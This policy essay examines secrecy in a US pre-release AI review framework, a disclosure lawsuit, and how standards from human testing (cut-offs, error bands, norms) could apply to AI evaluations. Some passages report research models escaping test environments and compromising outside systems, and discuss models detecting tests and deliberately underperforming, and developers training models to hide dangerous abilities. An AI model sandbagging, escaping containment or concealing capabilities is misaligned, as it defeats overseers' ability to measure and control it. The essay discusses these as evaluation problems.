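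The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and chose not to publish it. People who attended briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition was clearly defined. During the review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

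Open models, which anyone can download, were exempt, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to include them. Under this exemption, the government could treat two models with identical scores on the cyber benchmark differently because of how their developers distribute them. There may be practical reasons for that, since the government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but that is also a reason to examine such a model before its release.

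Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller developers worried the framework would favour large firms with "government-approved" models. Semafor reports a concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. If developers did not volunteer, the system would miss dangerous models however good its benchmark was.

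The government may also publish less from its existing tests. Gizmodo relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order. Outsiders could have compared those reports with the companies' own results.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Some secrecy is normal in testing. Publishers of intelligence tests protect their questions because seeing them in advance inflates scores. Similarly, developers could train a model on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident. A cyber benchmark may include working attacks on real software, which would be dangerous to publish. If the threshold were public, a developer could try to avoid a review by keeping its model just below it, and foreign governments could learn which abilities US agencies consider most useful to an attacker.

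These reasons are much weaker for the rest of the process. A test publisher can keep its questions secret and still report the test's reliability and how it set the norms. The government could describe how a developer can challenge a designation, or how often repeated tests give different answers, without revealing the tasks. Independent assessors with security clearances could examine the tasks.

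There is also a good argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence, provided the withdrawal is short. On 12 June officials may not have known whether the bypass was narrow. If they waited and the problem turned out to be serious, attackers could do irreversible damage, whereas Anthropic could switch the models back on after a false alarm.

A false alarm still does harm. Defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else, which was Moussouris's main complaint. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. That would be serious, because officials depend on companies and researchers to report such weaknesses. The need for speed also becomes a weaker explanation for withholding the order's reasons as time passes. By the end of June Anthropic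 had blocked the technique, so publishing at least the general reasons would have carried less risk than on the first day.

Reviewing a model before release avoids some of these problems because it can find a weakness before millions of people depend on the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early access may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible misuse sooner. It also warns that developers might decline to take part, 30 days might be too short, and attackers might target the sensitive information the government collects about models.

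The White House defended the executive order as a limited measure, saying in a statement quoted by PBS that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about its vague description of the models that would qualify. After the administration decided to keep the framework private, a commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) said this violated the rule of law.

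### The lawsuit for disclosure

Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the programme. In mid-September the government produced 132 pages, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

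The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The government had found 30 relevant records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them:

| Records | Pages | What the government says they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework, dated 31 July 2026 |
| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority |
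| 28 | 46 | Messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access |

The messages date from 25 June onwards. The government was therefore approving partners about five weeks before the date on the framework.

The government justified withholding the framework by citing national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice. It withheld the messages partly because they drew on companies' confidential customer lists. That is an understandable reason to hide the names, but not necessarily the criteria for choosing them.

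The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been referring only to parts of it. A judge could ask the government to explain the discrepancy.

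By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold, so if it wins, the public will learn how the government runs its reviews and who takes part, but not whether the test measures what an attacker could do with a model.

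## Safeguards from human testing and whether they suit AI evaluations

Under the testing profession's own rules, a publisher that sells schools a test must disclose its purpose, its error rates and the reasons for its cut-off. Three American organisations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have jointly published these rules since 1966 as the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The current edition dates from 2014 and is being revised. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that members want the revision to cover AI and automation, among other topics.

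The *Standards* were written for tests of people. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

### Evidence for each use

Under the *Standards*, test developers must name a test's intended uses and supply evidence for each. Anyone who uses the scores must judge whether that evidence applies to their own case and justify any new use. For example, a school district that has shown its test predicts how well children do in kindergarten still needs separate evidence before using it to turn low scorers away.

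This rule suits AI evaluations well. A company that uses a set of virology questions to argue that a model can't help a beginner is using the questions for a new purpose, and should have to support that use. Two recent guides give similar advice. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) tells readers to treat a safety evaluation like any other experiment and ask what was measured and which claims that supports. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

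The rule needs one change for AI evaluations, because setting aside an unvalidated test may be the more dangerous choice. A school with no evidence for using a test can keep the child in an ordinary class, but if a government ignores an unvalidated AI test, the developer releases the model anyway. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries used such demands to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose that regulation begin by producing evidence about risks. A government could therefore act on a provisional test, as long as it also required someone to find out whether the test works.

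### The technical manual

Publishers of tests for people also write a technical manual, which explains how they built the test, whom they tried it on, how reliable the scores are and how they set any cut-off. AI companies publish system cards, but each company decides what goes into its own. Holz gives a recent example of the problem in *Who checks what AI can do?*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

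A manual for an AI evaluation would need some entries that a manual for a human test does not. It would have to list which version of the model took the test, what tools it had, how many attempts and how much computation it was allowed, whether its safeguards were on, and how much material similar to the test the developer had used in training. A related rule in the *Standards* requires anyone who claims that coaching hardly affects people's scores on a test to document how much it does.

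### Choosing a cut-off by the Angoff method

The *Standards* require testers to explain how they chose a cut-off. One widely used procedure is the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, gives practical guidance.

A panel of experts first describes a borderline test taker, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each expert then estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects a borderline test taker to get, and the average of these sums becomes the cut-off. Suppose three teachers do this for five questions from a test for an advanced mathematics course.

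| Question | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Total | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

The average is 3 out of 5, which would be 60 on a test of 100 similar questions. The three teachers' totals would be 60, 70 and 50. Their standard deviation is 10 points, so the average has a standard error of 10 / √3, or about 5.8 points. Another panel of three could easily have chosen 55 or 65. With twelve teachers who disagreed as much, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points.

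Asking more teachers can't settle what "deserves to pass" should mean, because that depends on how many places there are and what happens to the pupils who fail. In *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that the language of standards is useful for AI in some respects but obscures important policy decisions in others. An Angoff cut-off can also obscure a policy decision if its decimal places make the decision look like a measurement.

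To set an AI threshold, biologists could imagine a model that gives beginners just enough help to count as significant, and estimate how often it would answer each laboratory question correctly. This would at least leave a record of who judged what. But the estimates would be much less reliable than the teachers', because teachers have taught many borderline pupils and can compare their guesses with real results, while nobody has observed a model known to be exactly at the threshold. Models can also answer a specialist's question correctly and then miss one that most people find easy, so biologists can't assume that a borderline model would get the easy questions right.

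It would be better to run uplift trials with several models of different ability and find the test score at which models start to help people do much better. Until someone does that, an Angoff panel is a reasonable stopgap.

### Error near the cut-off

The *Standards* call for testers to report the standard error near each cut-off, because a small error there can change the decision. This practice is easy to apply to AI evaluations. Suppose a company decides to add safeguards if a model can do 60% of a class of tasks, and the model succeeds on 27 of 50 of them, or 54%. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50), or about 7 points, so the 95% band runs from 40% to 68%, and the company can't tell which side of the cut-off the model is on. With 500 tasks and the same success rate, the band would run from about 50% to 58%, and the company could be fairly confident that the model was below the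 cut-off.

Writing 450 more tasks is expensive if each takes an expert a day. Running the original 50 again costs much less, but it reduces only the error in estimating how often the model succeeds on those 50 tasks. It doesn't show whether the tasks are typical.

### Norms without a population

A child's IQ score has meaning because thousands of other children took the same test, but there is no comparable population of AI models. Developers have made only a small number of frontier models, many of them closely related, and next year's models will be different. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that this makes it hard to tell whether 90% on an evaluation is excellent or merely good. Comparing two models gives a rough idea of which is more capable, but little idea of how capable either one is.

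The lack of norms is less of a problem for dangerous-capability tests than it first appears, since not every test needs them. A driving examiner judges whether a learner can drive safely, however well other learners drive. Similarly, a capability threshold concerns what an attacker could do with the model. The tester still needs evidence connecting the score to that outcome, which AI evaluations mostly lack.

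Norming also involves linking each new version of a test to the old one, which is where the US military's conversion table went wrong. The *Standards* require testers to describe their reference groups and check that long-running scales stay stable. The military's experience suggests that someone independent should also repeat the linking. AI testers have an advantage here because they can keep old models and give the same copies both versions of a test under identical conditions, whereas the military's applicants may have tried harder on the version that counted. But the small number of models is again a weakness, and an outsider can do this only if the developers keep old models available.

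### More than one score

The *Standards* say that schools should not base a major decision about a pupil on a single test score. Combining evidence would help with AI models too, but how much depends on whether the tests fail for different reasons. If each of two tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the model deliberately underperforms on both, the second test may add nothing. Two sets of written questions are more likely to share a fault than a set of questions and a laboratory trial.

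However, if each test independently raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models, and either alarm is enough to trigger safeguards, 19% of harmless models will get safeguards they don't need.

### Consequences

Testers should also watch what happens once people use the scores, since even accurate scores can lead to harm. The courts' questions about racial disparities in special classes don't apply directly to an AI model, because a model doesn't belong to a disadvantaged group and its score can't send it to a worse school.

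The consequences still affect people. A biology filter can block a student's homework, and limiting access to trusted partners can leave a small hospital without a tool that a large bank has. The rule also gives regulators a reason to watch developers, who have less reason to look hard for dangerous abilities if a high score leads to restrictions.

### Retesting, preparation and holding back

A person who retakes an intelligence test remembers some of it and usually does better. A fresh copy of a model remembers nothing from earlier attempts, so testers can run a whole evaluation a hundred times and count how often the model scores above the cut-off. They can also give identical copies the same tasks and change only the tools or only the wording, whereas a psychologist cannot give the same child the same test both with and without coaching.

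Other differences make AI evaluations harder. Parents could pay for a few months of coaching before the eleven-plus, but an AI developer builds the test taker, often writes the test, and decides when to run it. Manheim warns that questions from earlier tests can end up in a model's training data, and that even when they don't, developers may train on similar material to raise scores.

The model may also change after the test. Employers face a milder version of this problem when a job changes and they need to validate its entry test again. For AI, the practical equivalent is to name in advance which changes require a new test, and to leave a margin for unforeseen improvements.

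A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Retesting doesn't solve this problem, because every copy may underperform in the same way. Testers might find evidence of it by comparing the model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need the same skills. A large gap would suggest the model was refusing or deliberately underperforming, although it could also mean the two sets of tasks were less similar than they looked.

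### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from failing to restrict a dangerous model, and L the loss from restricting a harmless one. If restricting a dangerous model prevents the harm, restriction is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

p > L / (L + H)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Such weak evidence would never be enough under a policy designed for people charged with a crime or children who might be placed in a special class. It can be reasonable when a missed danger could be catastrophic and a false alarm only delays a product.

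It also means that most alarms will be false. If 100 models each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, the company should restrict all of them, and about 98 of those restrictions will be unnecessary. People will stop respecting the rule if each false alarm takes a popular product away from everyone. L is smaller for a milder response, such as a narrow filter, than for withdrawing a model, so weaker evidence can justify the milder response.

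### Who should do the testing

Most current proposals would have someone other than the developer run or check the tests. The most specific proposal for the classified federal benchmark is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets and applies the threshold. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants public criteria for choosing the trusted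 partners who get models early.

This would make the assessors independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors many of these centres and includes the NSA. How much they could correct would also depend on their instructions. An assessor told only to rerun the benchmark could catch a mistake in running it, but would need permission to question the tasks and the threshold to find a mistake like the military's.

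Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside testing to be compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

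Amodei has an obvious interest in that process, since the June order had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models without one. The process is still a good idea, because a developer that can see and contest the evidence can point out errors. But the proposal gives more detail on who should test than on what would make a test good enough to justify blocking a model. A compulsory test with no evidence to support its cut-off would give the government more power without making its decisions more accurate.

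Access has the same limitation. Important AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing are advancing faster than the science. An accountant can audit a company because there are rules for what belongs in its accounts, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The older rules for human testing would help by making a company state its claim, test and cut-off before the evaluators arrive.

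*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that a company submit its model at least a week before release and that the auditor commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company wanted its own tools used, the auditor would also report a score from a standard set-up. Auditors would take money from companies, governments and donors, and none would depend on a single funder. A week is long enough to rerun automated tests but not to run an uplift trial. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the company released the same model the auditor tested.

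### Public tests and secret questions

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, publish a tier of standard tests alongside the classified ones. Taylor helped set up the federal effort in 2023 and now runs a company, Axiomatic AI. He would start with areas such as biodefence and child safety. He would also have federal agencies require evidence from the public tests when they buy AI systems, including what the seller checked, by what method, and how uncertain the results are. This evidence would be close to a technical manual, which a large buyer can ask for without a new law.

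People usually object that publishing a test shows others how to get round it. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public, and that people trust them for that reason. But a public encryption algorithm remains secure because its users keep their keys secret, and a test's questions are more like the key. A developer that had them could train a model to answer them, which would make the model look more able than it is. In a dangerous-capability test, the greater worry is that a developer could train the model to fail the questions while it keeps the dangerous ability. Taylor's comparison therefore supports publishing the method and the error rates, but it doesn't show that the questions should be public.

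Staged disclosure deals with part of this problem. Testers could publish the method immediately, show the tasks to cleared assessors, and release old tasks after replacing them. This works fairly well for cybersecurity, because a flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. It works badly for biology, because information on how to make a pathogen remains dangerous, so testers may never be able to publish some of the questions.

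Held-back questions are a better safeguard against training on the test, but only if the developer doesn't see them during the evaluation. Normally it could, because the model runs on the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes an evaluation at Google DeepMind in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organisation AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts.

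The pilot is good evidence that two parties who don't want to share their secrets can still run a test together. It used a small model and sets of prompts, so it is weaker evidence about tasks in which a model uses tools for hours. Keeping questions secret also doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones, or show that the questions measure the right thing. Independent experts still have to see the questions to judge that.

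### Tests that take longer than a model lasts

The US military spent much of the 1980s checking its entry test against hands-on job performance. It could use the results for years because the test and the jobs changed slowly. Taylor describes AI developers as shipping a new product every six months, so a developer may replace a model before researchers finish a trial of it.

Taylor proposes testing during development. Chip makers who measure each step of production can find out which one went wrong, which they couldn't learn by testing only the finished chips. He wants government engineers working alongside the companies' teams, and thinks the federal effort's biggest mistake in 2023 was not putting them there. Earlier testing would give everyone more time to respond, but it wouldn't shorten an uplift trial, and evaluators who work beside a team every day may become less willing to criticise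 it.

Researchers could also validate a cheap test against human trials instead of running a trial for every model. If trials with several models showed that people start to get significant help once a model scores about 70% on the test, testers could use that score for the next model without waiting for another trial. The link between scores and help might not last, especially once developers began training on similar questions, so researchers would have to keep running trials and correct the cut-off as results came in. A company or government would be using a cut-off based on models one or two generations old, but would know when it was next due to be checked.
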